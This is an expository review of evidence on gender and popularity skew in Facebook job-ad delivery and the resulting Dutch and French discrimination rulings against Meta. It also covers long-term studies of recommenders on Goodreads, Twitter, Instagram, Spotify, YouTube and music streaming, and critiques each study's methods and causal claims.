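Global Witness, a research and campaign organization based in England, ran real job advertisements on Facebook in France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. According to Ekklesia, 90.9% of the people who saw its mechanic advertisements across the six countries were men, and 78.6% of those who saw its preschool teacher advertisements were women. In the Netherlands, women made up 97% of the audience for a receptionist job, and men made up 79% of the audience for a chef job.

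The gender mix of the audience for job ads varied between countries. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination* reports that women were 39% of the people who saw an ad for a psychologist job in India, but the majority in Europe and South Africa. Ads for pilot jobs also reached a more gender-balanced audience in South Africa than elsewhere.

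Such figures are hard to interpret one at a time. If only 30% of the Indian users online were women, a 39% share would mean that the advertisement was shown disproportionately to women. Comparing two jobs in the same country avoids this problem if the advertisements ran at the same time and to the same audience. The gap between mechanics and preschool teachers averaged about 70 percentage points, which is too large for ordinary differences in who was online to plausibly explain.

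Unlike Imana and colleagues, Global Witness compared jobs that require different training. Its results are good evidence that Facebook delivered these advertisements very unevenly, but they can't show whether the system was responding to people's qualifications, their other interests or gender itself. Facebook told Global Witness that its system uses different kinds of information to show people the advertisements that will interest them most. This explanation defends the use of prediction and is consistent with the results.

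### The Dutch ruling

Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights foundation, took the evidence to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which assesses complaints under Dutch equal treatment law. On 18 February 2025, the Institute ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had engaged in indirect gender discrimination. Indirect discrimination of this kind occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of one gender at a disadvantage without sufficient justification.

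Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' lawyers, explain the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The Institute treated showing job advertisements as a service, so equal treatment law applied to Meta as well as to employers. It decided that Global Witness's tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to refute but failed to. The Institute also held that Meta has a duty to investigate how far its algorithm promotes stereotypes and to counteract them, and that Meta hadn't shown it had done so.

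MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* describes a concern raised in a case involving Meta, that an algorithm trained on users' clicks can build a biased picture of them and reinforce stereotypes if nobody monitors it. Meta acknowledged that its algorithm can use data on gender, and did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. The algorithm may not need this data, since browsing and clicks can act as proxies for gender.

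The shift in the burden of proof limits what the ruling can add to the scientific evidence. Global Witness didn't have to identify the cause of the skew, and the Institute didn't have to measure whether it was growing. Meta had internal data that could have answered both questions, and under the law its failure to give a convincing answer counted against it. That is reasonable in a discrimination case, but it doesn't establish that a feedback loop had widened the gap.

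The Institute's rulings are not legally binding, and it can't impose fines. But an evaluation found that more than three quarters of its findings of discrimination lead to measures, according to a government letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate. That figure covers many kinds of organization, and a small employer can change a practice much more easily than Meta can redesign an advertising system used in many countries.

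The Institute had already considered a learning algorithm in 2023, when it decided that the Dutch dating app Breeze was justified in suspecting its own algorithm of discriminating against dark-skinned users, and that Breeze had to prevent this. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) describes the decision. In both cases the Institute expected the company to deal with discriminatory results, whether or not anyone had intended them.

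### The French ruling and Meta's response

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent public body that handles discrimination complaints, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that Facebook's system for distributing job offers treats users differently because of their gender and constitutes indirect discrimination, as quoted in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. The French women's organization Fondation des Femmes had joined the complaints based on Global Witness's tests.

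NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* reports that the French rights watchdog recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France ensure job advertisements are delivered without discrimination, and set a three-month deadline. Meta rejected the ruling on 4 November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

The deadline was in January 2026. Like the Dutch Institute, the Défenseur des droits can't fine a company that ignores its recommendations, although it can make the refusal public. Anyone who wants damages or an enforceable order has to go to court. The rulings can support such a case, but a judge could weigh the evidence differently.

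Meta's earlier public comments mostly concern targeting. A spokesperson said in a statement quoted by MediaLaws that the company doesn't let advertisers target job advertisements by gender. But Global Witness and the academic auditors were testing what happens when an advertiser doesn't target by gender. Meta had agreed in a settlement with the US Justice Department to build a system, now known as the Variance Reduction System, that corrects the delivery of housing advertisements.

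Researchers could check the rulings' practical effect by rerunning the same pairs of job advertisements in France, the Netherlands and a country without a ruling. If the gap narrowed only in France and the Netherlands, that would suggest Meta had changed its delivery there in response.

### Would retraining widen the gap?

All these audits measured skew over hours or days. The studies from 2019, 2021 and 2023 can't be combined to show a trend, because they used different jobs, pictures, audiences and countries. Clicks on unevenly delivered advertisements may make the next round of delivery more uneven, depending on what the system learns from them.

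Suppose 10,000 men and 1,000 women see a job advertisement, and 110 of the men and 9 of the women click. A system that divides clicks by views estimates response rates of 1.1% for men and 0.9% for women, so the unequal delivery does not change its predictions. But a system that looks for people similar to those who clicked will work from a group that is 92% male, and may favour men more strongly next time. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences, a tool that finds people who resemble those on an advertiser's existing list, could have a similar effect if an employer supplied a list of past applicants.

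Even a system that calculates response rates correctly can preserve an old gap. In the simplest auction above, the advertisement is worth 9 cents for a woman, the best competitor is always worth 10, and no woman sees it. If women's interest then rises to match men's, the system cannot detect the change because it gets no clicks from women. It keeps predicting 0.9%, so the gap becomes entrenched but does not grow. A small amount of exploration would correct the prediction.

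A slower feedback loop could also run through the labour market. If fewer women see advertisements for mechanic jobs, fewer may apply and get hired, and women may become less likely to click on such advertisements in future. The audits counted who saw an advertisement, not who applied or got the job, so they provide no direct evidence on whether this happens.

Outsiders could test whether the gap grows by running the same pairs of advertisements every few months for several years. Imana and colleagues spent nearly $5,000 on their experiments, so a regulator could afford this. To separate the effect of past delivery from other causes of a widening gap, Meta could show a sample of job advertisements to randomly chosen members of their target audiences. It could then train one copy of its model on clicks from these views and another on clicks from an equal number of views under ordinary delivery,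 and compare who would be shown the next job advertisement under each.

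## Long-term records from deployed recommenders

Researchers have followed several recommenders for much longer than the advertising audits lasted, using public profiles, company records or panels of internet users. The main studies cover five services:

| Service | Period | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodreads | 2007–2017 | Before and after the site added algorithmic recommendations | Women's share of books, concentration, variety of genres |
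| MovieLens | Each user's rating history after the first few months | Users who followed recommendations and users who ignored them | Variety of films |
| Twitter | Nine weeks in 2010 | Before and after Twitter began suggesting accounts to follow | New followers of popular and less popular accounts |
| Spotify | July 2018 to July 2019 | Music that listeners chose and music chosen for them | Variety of songs |
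| YouTube | 2016–2019 | Viewing at different times, and on YouTube and other websites | Political content |

Only the Goodreads study tracks a gap between social groups (male and female authors) over time. The other four measure variety, popularity or politics.

### Ten years of reading on Goodreads

Researchers rarely have data from before a service had a recommender, but they do for Goodreads. Its members list and rate books, and for the first few years they got recommendations only from each other. In 2011 the site began using an algorithm to recommend books to anyone who had rated at least 20. Vaez Barenji and colleagues used public records from 876,145 members, covering January 2007 to October 2017, to test algorithms and to look for changes in members' behaviour after the recommender launched.

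The rise in women's share of members' reading, from about 30% to just over 50%, came before the launch, so algorithmic recommendations can't have caused it. The share then stayed fairly level until 2017, apart from a small jump around 2014. The recommendations may not have affected the balance, or they may have held it near 50% when it would otherwise have kept rising, which would be entrenchment. Figures for the whole site aren't enough to tell which happened.

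Women wrote about 40% of the books in the dataset whose author's gender is known, so in the later years their books received a larger share of attention than their share of the catalogue.

Concentration was high throughout, even higher for authors than for books, and it changed little after 2012. The variety of genres in members' monthly activity declined gradually from about the same time. Vaez Barenji and colleagues suggest that recommendations may have contributed to this decline, but they found no clear break in any of their measures around the launch. They also note that algorithmic recommendations are much less prominent on Goodreads than on many other services. The result is therefore weak evidence about a music app that chooses the next song automatically.

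Some of the algorithms that the researchers retrained on this log produced recommendations that became steadily more concentrated after 2012, although members' activity did not. Members never saw these recommendations, so they couldn't act on them and complete the feedback loop.

Goodreads could get a better comparison from its 20-book rule. Members who had rated 18 or 19 books at the launch were probably much like those who had rated 20 or 21, but only the second group could get recommendations straight away. If the two groups' reading diverged over the following weeks, the recommendations would be the likely cause.

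### MovieLens users who ignored recommendations

*Exploring the filter bubble* (Nguyen, 2014) compared MovieLens users who followed the recommendations with users who didn't, to test whether recommendations narrow what people watch.

The researchers removed each user's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had chosen those films to learn the person's tastes. They also removed ratings from the next three months, when people often rate films they saw before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten. "Followers" had taken a recommendation in at least half of their blocks, and "ignorers" had never taken one. They used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in each block were, and compared this similarity at the beginning and end of each group's rating history.

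The films that MovieLens recommended became more alike over time, and so did the films people rated. But the choices of users who followed the recommendations narrowed less than those of users who ignored them. As in the shopping simulations with zero adoption, variety fell even without recommendations, so studying only the followers would have made the recommender seem responsible for the whole decline.

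*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019), the source of the earlier simulation of risk-averse users, offers the explanation that a recommendation gives such users information making an unfamiliar film seem less risky.

The evidence that recommendations preserved variety is only moderate, because users chose whether to follow them. Comparing changes within each group removes any constant difference between users who followed recommendations and those who ignored them, but it doesn't account for the possibility that followers were curious people whose tastes would have narrowed more slowly anyway.

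### Twitter's suggestions and popular accounts

Twitter launched "Who to Follow", which suggests accounts to follow, on 30 July 2010 and extended it to everyone within about a week. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) compares the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after this rollout. New follows rose from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day. Accounts with up to 10,000 followers gained new followers about 15% faster, while those with at least 100,000 gained them about 50% faster.

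This happened even though Twitter's method doesn't give popular accounts an obviously unfair number of suggestions. It mostly suggests "friends of friends", meaning accounts followed by the accounts a user already follows. Su and colleagues analysed a simple version that takes two random steps through the network, first to an account the user follows and then to an account that one follows. They proved that if the network's links are otherwise random,

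chance of suggesting an account ≈ its followers / all follow links in the network

An account with twice as many followers has twice as many links leading to it, so the second step is twice as likely to end there.

If everyone gets suggestions in proportion to their followers, one might expect everyone to benefit equally. But popular accounts had been growing more slowly in percentage terms. Before the launch, accounts with 100 to 1,000 followers grew by about 0.3% a day, and those with over a million by about 0.1%. Suppose suggestions add another 0.05% a day to both:

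| | Account with 1,000 followers | Account with 1,000,000 followers |
|---|---|---|
| New followers a day without suggestions | 3 | 1,000 |
| Extra followers a day from suggestions | 0.5 | 500 |
| Increase in new followers | 17% | 50% |
| Total growth a day | 0.35% | 0.15% |

These increases are close to those Su and colleagues measured. The suggestions help the larger account more, but the smaller one still grows faster in percentage terms, so the ratio between them keeps shrinking, as the last row shows. In the real data, too, the most popular accounts had the slowest percentage growth both before and after the launch. The suggestions amplified popularity compared with growth without them, but this doesn't mean the most popular accounts' share of all followers was rising.

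Users' responses gave popular accounts a further advantage. In data from October 2015, Twitter suggested the most popular accounts somewhat less often per follower than average, probably because it had adjusted its method to increase diversity. But users who saw one of these accounts suggested were more than three times as likely as average to click "follow". Changing the algorithm alone may therefore not remove this advantage.

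The timing of the jump is good evidence that the suggestions caused it, since Twitter released no other major product at the time. An earlier IBM experiment that Su and colleagues describe also supports the result. It divided users of a social network into groups of about 600 that got different kinds of suggestion, and friend-of-friend suggestions again helped popular users most.

However, four weeks is too short to show the long-term effect, and some of the new follows would probably have happened later anyway. In simulations, *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023) found that friend-of-friend suggestions can make connections more equal at first and much less equal later. The effects could also persist after the suggestions stopped.

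*Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024), a later audit, illustrates how much a finding of popularity bias depends on the comparison. Test accounts that followed Twitter's suggestions ended up following users who were more popular than those followed by test accounts that relied on social endorsement, but about as popular as those followed by ordinary Twitter users.

### Gender and suggested contacts on Instagram

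Unlike Su and colleagues, Ana-Andreea Stoica and colleagues at Columbia University compared men with women, using data on 550,000 Instagram users. Their study is not a long-term record of a deployed recommender because, as Martineau (2018) explains in *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women*, they collected the data before Instagram began suggesting friends of friends. They ran two standard algorithms on the network of likes and comments. One scores pairs of users by the contacts they share, and the other takes two random steps through the network, as in the analysis of Twitter.

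Women were 54% of the users. The table gives their share of the accounts that reached each level:

| | At least 10 | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Connections through likes and comments | 48% | 54% |
| Suggestions based on shared contacts | 36% | 26% |
| Suggestions based on two random steps | 30% | 28% |

Martineau describes most of these figures as percentages of all women. They are more likely to be women's share of the accounts, because the corresponding figures for men and women add up to 100%.

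The first column exaggerates the effect of the algorithms because it compares groups of very different sizes. An account needed at least 320 connections to be in the top 0.1% by connections, but only 12 suggestions to be in the top 0.1% by suggestions from the random-step method. Getting 10 suggestions was therefore far more unusual than having 10 connections. The second column compares equally selective groups, but its first figure is doubtful because The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018) reports that women were already under-represented among the best-connected accounts. Both articles report that the algorithms made women's share fall more sharply towards the top.

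Women were a majority in this network, so being outnumbered can't explain their disadvantage. The Morning Paper attributes it to unequal homophily, the tendency to connect with similar people. Men were 1.2 times as likely to like or comment on men's photos as on women's, while women favoured other women by a factor of only 1.1. Algorithms that follow existing connections reproduce this difference.

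Stoica and colleagues also built a mathematical model of a growing network with a minority group. Each new account either chooses a contact at random or copies a connection from an existing account, which favours well-connected accounts. It always accepts a contact from its own group but sometimes rejects one from the other group. In the long run, the minority's share of connections settles below its share of accounts. If some contacts come from two-step suggestions, the share settles even lower.

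The model shows how a feedback loop could work, and the Instagram data show that real connections contain the kind of imbalance the loop depends on. But nobody on Instagram saw these suggestions, so the study can't show whether people would have accepted them. Horta Ribeiro (2022) recommended testing such effects on real services. Instagram could do this by withholding suggestions from randomly chosen new users and, a year later, comparing the share of women they follow with the share among other new users.

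### A year of listening on Spotify

In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) studied over 100 million listeners. They separated "organic" listening, such as searches and users' own playlists, from "programmed" listening, such as radio and personalized playlists. Their main data cover 28 days in July 2019. To track changes, they also used data from the same part of each of the previous 12 months.

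They wanted a measure of variety that takes account of how similar songs are. The Gini coefficient and entropy treat someone who plays two Beatles songs equally often the same as someone who divides their time between funk and Gregorian chant. Anderson and colleagues instead represented each song as an arrow, with songs that often appear in the same playlists pointing in similar directions. A listener's score is

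score = average over all plays of cos(angle between the song and the listener's average direction)

A higher score means less variety. If someone plays two songs equally often and the songs' arrows are 20 degrees apart, each arrow is 10 degrees from the average and the score is 0.98. If the arrows are 90 degrees apart, the score is 0.71.

For most people, programmed listening was less varied than organic listening. Listeners whose variety increased between July 2018 and July 2019 also shifted towards organic listening, compared with those whose variety decreased. The researchers stress that this is an association and that they can't say what caused it. People may choose a radio station when they want similar songs and search when they want something different. Someone who becomes interested in jazz may also start searching more, in which case the change in taste would cause the change in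 listening method.

The "programmed" category also includes charts and playlists compiled by editors. *Follow the guides* (2021), another study of streaming histories, found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations can push variety in opposite directions, depending on the listener. Anderson and colleagues' result therefore does not isolate the effect of algorithms.

Anderson and colleagues found no practically significant difference in variety between male and female listeners. They compared the two groups over a single month, so the result doesn't show whether a gap was growing or shrinking.

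### Four years of YouTube viewing

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) tested a common claim that recommendations lead people towards extreme political videos. The study used browsing records from January 2016 to December 2019 for 309,813 Americans on a panel run by the research company Nielsen. The records cover visits to other websites as well as YouTube. The researchers classified videos by channel, with a separate "anti-woke" category for channels that oppose progressive ideas about social justice.

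| Share of all time spent watching YouTube | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| News | 8% | 11% |
| Far-right channels | 0.17% | 0.30% |
| Anti-woke channels | 0.31% | 1.02% |

Far-right viewing grew faster than news viewing as a whole, although the number of people who mainly watched far-right channels fell slightly after late 2016. A feedback loop could explain this growth, but so could rising demand or a larger supply of videos.

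Hosseinmardi and colleagues looked for signs that YouTube's recommender was leading people to far-right videos. About 36% of far-right views came directly after another YouTube video, compared with 40% for left-leaning channels. Another 8% came from YouTube's homepage, which also shows recommendations, so recommendations could have led to about 44% of far-right views, compared with 51% for left-leaning channels. Other websites led to 41% of far-right views. The figures for recommendations include people who would have found the same video anyway, but they give no sign that recommendations played an unusually large part in far-right viewing.

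Far-right videos were also no more common towards the end of a long viewing session than at the start. This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube typically leads people to extremes within a single session. It is weaker evidence against a slow feedback loop, which could change what people see at the start of each session as the system retrains over months. People who watched far-right channels were three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right websites. The researchers conclude that viewing mostly reflects preferences that people also have outside YouTube, but accept that their evidence can't rule out an effect of recommendations.

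### Newer data from Chinese video services

Shang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform*, recorded what 10,000 volunteers watched over six months on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service, but analysed only the first week. In that week, the proportion of people who saw an unusually narrow range of video categories stayed stable among active users and rose among those who watched fewer than three videos a day. The recommender may not be the cause, because people who watch fewer videos usually see fewer categories. The records include users' gender, age and city, so researchers could use the full six months to check whether gaps between these groups change.

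Two other recent studies used simulated users. *PersonaAct* (2026) found that recommendations became less varied as its simulated users interacted with the video service Bilibili. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) found that changing an account's declared age or gender hardly affected how many potentially harmful videos featuring teenagers it was shown on Douyin and Kwai. But browsing the comments on such videos raised one account's exposure to them by more than 40 percentage points. This suggests that behaviour affects recommendations on these services more than declared age or gender does, though real girls and boys may behave differently from each other and so still get different recommendations.

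### No comparison group

Goodreads and Twitter made their recommendations available site-wide, so neither study had a comparison group without them. The YouTube panel also could not show what people would have watched without a recommender.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compared what real people watched with what automated accounts watched when they followed YouTube's recommendations. Four accounts first watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One then watched the next 60 videos from that history, while the other three chose from the recommendations by simple rules, such as always taking the first suggestion. The researchers used the histories of 125 people, including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched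 videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched, and the difference was largest for the most partisan viewers.

This is stronger evidence than the panel alone, but it compares only the next 60 videos. Earlier recommendations may already have influenced what the real people chose, so the experiment can't show what they would have preferred had they never used the recommender.

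### New users and people who leave

A service's average can change even if nobody's behaviour does. Suppose women on a book site choose books by women 60% of the time, men choose them 20% of the time, and everyone reads the same number of books. If women grow from 25% to 75% of the members, the share of books by women rises from 30% to 50%. This increase is the same size as the change on Goodreads, although the figures for men and women readers are invented. Following the same members over time would show whether individuals had changed.

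*Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), a study of TikTok histories that users donated, measured each person's activity relative to the date they took part, because people joined at different times. This makes the histories easier to compare, but each point on the common timeline then covers different calendar dates, so a change in TikTok's algorithm would affect people at different points on it.

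People who leave can also distort the results. Among Spotify's least active subscribers, the share who left within a year was 30 percentage points above the overall average for those with the narrowest tastes and 5 points above it for those with the broadest. If a service with 1,000 listeners of each kind lost 40% of those with narrow tastes and 15% of those with broad tastes, the share with broad tastes would rise from 50% to 59%, although nobody's taste had changed. If women got worse recommendations and left more often, the accuracy gap among the remaining users could shrink for the same reason.

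Some records are also missing. The Goodreads data leave out private profiles, as well as accounts deleted before the data were collected. About 20% of the YouTube videos in the panel's records were no longer available, including everything from channels that YouTube had closed, such as Infowars. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had to estimate the political category of these videos, partly from what people watched before and after them.

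### Changes to the algorithm

A long record usually covers several versions of a recommender. YouTube substantially changed its recommendations in 2019, the last year of the panel study. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested the system with automated accounts after those changes, so their results can't show whether recommendations promoted partisan videos in 2016. Vaez Barenji and colleagues don't know which algorithm Goodreads introduced in 2011 or how it changed later.

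Different versions of a recommender can have opposite effects. In a randomized experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) found that better recommendations moved plays from a few very popular titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones. If an earlier version had concentrated viewing, a ten-year record might show little overall change. Companies could make such records much more useful by publishing the dates of major changes to their recommenders.

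### Who controls the data

Companies hold the most useful data and decide what to release. The Twitter study had one author who worked at Twitter, and the Spotify study's five authors all had positions at Spotify. Even the Twitter team no longer had the suggestions shown in 2010, so it used data from 2015. To protect confidential information, it published the rates of suggestions and clicks only relative to the average.

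Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act also lets outside researchers obtain data from very large services to study systemic risks, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Axel Bruns reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that these risks include discrimination and that the law covers about 25 services, each with over 45 million users in the EU.

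The other sources available to researchers have large gaps. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) lists the data they can get from TikTok's research interface or from users who donate their data. Neither source includes an account's gender. The research interface doesn't provide the history of what appeared in someone's feed, and donated data include only part of it. Researchers could ask donors for their gender, but they would still lack the full feed history.

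To measure a gender gap among creators, researchers could use Article 40 to request monthly totals of how often TikTok showed videos by men and by women, with views from recommendations and from search counted separately. TikTok may not know every creator's gender, so the researchers might have to classify a sample of accounts themselves and request totals for that sample.

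## Artist gender and nationality in music streaming, studied by several methods

Public databases list the gender of many musicians, so researchers have used several methods to study whether recommendations reduce women's share of listening. Two studies largely agree on share, but they seem to conflict when a result about rank from one is compared with a result about share from the other. In a test on old listening records, the first woman appeared, on average, seven or eight places down the list of recommendations. On Spotify, women had a slightly larger share of recommended plays than of the plays listeners chose for themselves.

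### Where the first woman appears

For *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) first interviewed nine musicians, seven of them men. All nine wanted music services to promote women's work, but most opposed steering listeners towards particular genres.

The researchers then tested the matrix factorization method of Hu and colleagues on two sets of Last.fm records, covering about 330,000 listeners in total. They kept only solo artists whose gender they could find in MusicBrainz, an open music encyclopedia. In the set they analysed most closely, women artists had 25.3% of past listening and almost the same share, 25.4%, of listeners' top ten artist recommendations. When the algorithm recommended songs instead of artists, women's share was 29.0%, a little above their share of listening.

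The order of the artists looked much worse for women. The first man appeared at place 1.6 on average and the first woman at place 7.8. (The paper's figures are one lower because they number the top place 0. The researchers' summary in The Conversation has listeners waiting until "song seven or eight".)

This could mean that the algorithm pushes women down everyone's list. But then men would fill more of the top places, and the first man would appear earlier than in a randomly ordered list. He actually appears later. A more likely explanation is that some listeners get mostly men and others mostly women. The first two rows of this table use invented lists in random order:

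| Lists | Women's share | First woman | First man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every list is 25% women | 25% | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Three quarters of lists are 10% women, the rest 70% | 25% | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Actual recommendations | 25.4% | 7.8 | 1.6 |

The second row comes close to the real figures without ranking women lower in any list. Listeners who get mostly men wait a long time for the first woman, which raises the average wait. Ekstrand and Kluver's book recommenders passed on much of each reader's leaning toward male or female authors, so they would produce lists that differ in this way.

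The algorithm may still rank women somewhat lower within each list, but the position of the first woman can't establish that. It measures how far down a list a listener goes before reaching a woman, whereas female artists' income from a service depends on their total exposure.

### Using the loop to raise women's share

Ferraro and colleagues also simulated 20 rounds of retraining, in which every listener played all ten recommended artists. They compared the ordinary algorithm with versions that moved every man down a fixed number of places. Moving men down seven places raised women's share of recommendations almost two percentage points above their original share of listening and reduced ranking accuracy by 4.9% on average. Moving them down 20 places raised women's share by more than six points and reduced accuracy by 15%.

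The researchers had to move fewer artists in later rounds because the retrained algorithm had begun to recommend more women itself. The feedback loop now favoured women, though real listeners might skip unfamiliar artists. At the start, women's share of recommendations had matched their share of listening, so the re-ranking reduced a gap that already existed in the data rather than one the algorithm had added.

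### Recommended and organic plays on Spotify

*Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming* (Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer, 2020) used 30 days of Spotify's records, starting in early April 2020. Bouyer and Cramer worked at Spotify. Where the artist's gender was known, women and mixed-gender groups had 21.75% of organic plays and 23.55% of recommended plays. The share ratio is 1.08, with organic plays as the baseline. The Last.fm ratios were 1.01 for artists and 1.14 for songs, so there is no sign in either study that recommendations reduce women's share.

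The difference on Spotify is only 1.8 percentage points, and it may have little to do with the algorithms, because Epps-Darling and colleagues also counted editors' playlists as recommendations. If editors and algorithms each supplied half of the recommended plays, women could have had 27% of the plays from editors' playlists and 20% of the plays from algorithmic ones. In that case, the algorithms would have lowered women's share of plays, and the editors would have raised it by more.

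Genre could also explain the difference. About 40% of pop plays had a woman among the performers, compared with 5% of rap and hip-hop plays. If Spotify offered only these two genres, an increase in pop's share of plays from 48% to 53% would raise women's share from 21.75% to 23.55%. Playlists that lean slightly towards pop could therefore explain the whole difference without favouring women within either genre.

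A larger share for women may also benefit only a few stars. On Last.fm, recommending the most popular songs gave women 67% of the recommendations, but these covered only 130 songs by women. Matrix factorization gave women 29% of the recommendations, spread over 18,825 songs. When Spotify's staff checked the gender of 1,330 artists by hand, they found more women, nonbinary artists and mixed groups among the least popular artists than at the middle levels. Solo women were more common again among the superstars.

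14% of the plays had no gender information. If that proportion was the same for organic and recommended plays, the missing data could cancel the difference only if women's share of the unlabelled plays was 11 percentage points higher in organic listening than in recommendations. That is possible but would be a large gap. On Last.fm, the researchers had gender labels for only about 65,000 of three million artists, partly because they left out bands.

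### Do recommendations change what people choose?

Epps-Darling and colleagues also tested whether people who hear more women artists in recommendations choose more women themselves. They calculated women artists' share of each subscriber's algorithmic playlist, editors' playlist and organic plays, using data from 200,000 paying subscribers in the United States over 28 days in September 2018. They then fitted an equation that predicts the organic share from the other two shares and the listener's age, gender and favourite genre.

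People who heard more women artists in recommendations also chose more women artists themselves, and the link with algorithmic playlists was stronger among men than among women. The equation explained about 37% of the variation between listeners, with a typical error of 15 percentage points.

The researchers describe the organic plays as "future" listening, but all three shares cover the same 28 days. The influence could therefore run the other way, from what people choose to what Spotify recommends. Suppose women always make up 10% of one listener's organic plays and 50% of another's, and Spotify matches each person's share in its playlists. Recommended listening would then predict organic listening perfectly, even if recommendations never changed anyone's habits. Controlling for favourite genre doesn't solve this, because two pop fans can differ in how often they play women.

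Comparing one month's recommendations with the next month's organic plays would help only a little, since a listener's lasting taste for certain singers affects both. Epps-Darling and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not causal. To measure the effect, Spotify would have to raise women's share in the playlists of randomly chosen listeners and see what those listeners later searched for. As in the podcast trial, the best measure would count only artists who had never appeared in those playlists.

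### Editors' playlists and the supply of songs

*Playlisting Favorites* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel, 2018), a European Commission working paper, examined whether Spotify's major playlists were biased against women. These playlists are not personalized, but a place on one of the largest added an average of 26.8 million plays to a song. Some of the data came from Everynoise, a website run by a data scientist at Spotify.

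The researchers took 6,650 songs from 2017 involving leading artists. They tested whether songs by women were as likely to get onto a playlist as songs by men in the same genre, with similar musical features and similar success the year before. Women's songs were more likely to appear on Today's Top Hits under two of the study's four definitions of a song by a woman, and less likely to appear on RapCaviar under three of the four.

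They used another test for New Music Friday, a weekly playlist of new songs with versions for different countries. If editors rank women's songs too low, those songs should do better than men's songs in the same position. By the stricter definitions, women's songs were almost four percentage points less likely than men's to reach the country's daily top 200, which suggests that the editors had favoured women. By the broadest definition, there was no clear difference.

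Aguiar and colleagues then estimated what women's share of plays would have been without any bias in the major playlists:

| What counts as a song by a woman | Actual share of plays | Estimated share without bias |
|---|---|---|
| All artists are women | 12.4% | 14.7% |
| All artists are women or mixed groups | 12.7% | 14.9% |
| The first artist is a woman | 22.5% | 22.9% |
| The first or second artist is a woman | 31.8% | 31.6% |

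Removing the bias changes women's share by at most 2.3 percentage points, while changing the definition changes it by more than 19. Aguiar and colleagues attribute women's low share mainly to supply, since only about a fifth of the songs by solo artists added to Spotify were by women. They estimated that fraction from first names, which they could match to a gender for only 30% of songs.

The study's first test compares artists who were equally successful in 2016, which limits what it can show about feedback loops. If earlier playlists had held women back, their lower success in 2016 would partly reflect that, but the test would treat it as an ordinary difference between artists. The study is good evidence that bias in the 2017 playlists added little to the gap that year, but weaker evidence that Spotify had played no part in creating it.

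### Does it matter how listeners choose?

In the 2021 simulation, listeners played everything they were offered. In *It's Not You, It's Me*, Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024) simulated four kinds of listener using Last.fm data. By then Ferraro worked for Pandora-SiriusXM, another music streaming company.

- The first kind played all ten recommended artists.
- The second played each one with a probability of one half.
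- The third worked down the list and might stop after any artist.
- The fourth did the same but was 10% more likely to play men.

After five rounds with two algorithms, the kind of listener made little difference to women's exposure, while re-ranking had a much larger effect. Even moving one woman to the top of each list increased women's overall exposure more than a rule designed to bring their share towards 50%. That rule applies only when the shortage of women becomes statistically significant, and by then men may already fill the first few places.

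The listeners were quite similar in whom they played. If a list is 25% women, someone who plays a random half of it still plays 25% women on average, and someone 10% more likely to play men plays about 23%. Each round's plays were also added to a log covering eight years, so one round could hardly change it. If the system had trained only on the latest plays and copied their gender balance, the same 10% preference would have cut women's share from 25% to 17% in five rounds. The simulation therefore doesn't show that listeners' preferences are unimportant over several years.

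The paper also cites Epps-Darling and colleagues as finding that recommending more women artists increased organic listening to women, but they found only a correlation between the two.

### Local music on Last.fm and Deezer

Last.fm appeals to music enthusiasts, so results from its data may not apply to an ordinary streaming service. Studies of local music (music by artists from the listener's own country) show how much the choice of dataset can matter.

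Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Oh, Behave!*, simulated 100 rounds of recommendations for about 12,000 Last.fm users, each of whom accepted one song per round. Local music was originally 18% of the average user's listening. The table shows how far the final recommendations differed from that original listening, in relative terms:

| Algorithm | Local music | US music |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular songs | −47.5% | +15.6% |
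| NeuMF | −39.7% | +17.0% |
| MultiVAE | −21.2% | +7.5% |
| Bayesian Personalized Ranking | −6.6% | +3.5% |
| LightGCN | −3.5% | +0.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | +0.4% | +4.8% |

With NeuMF, local music's share fell to about 11%. The nearest-neighbour method left the average almost unchanged because some users' gains in local music offset other users' losses. Yet it changed individual users' mix of local, American and other music the most of the five personalized algorithms. Lesota and colleagues also found that American music did not always replace local music, since songs from other foreign countries often gained instead.

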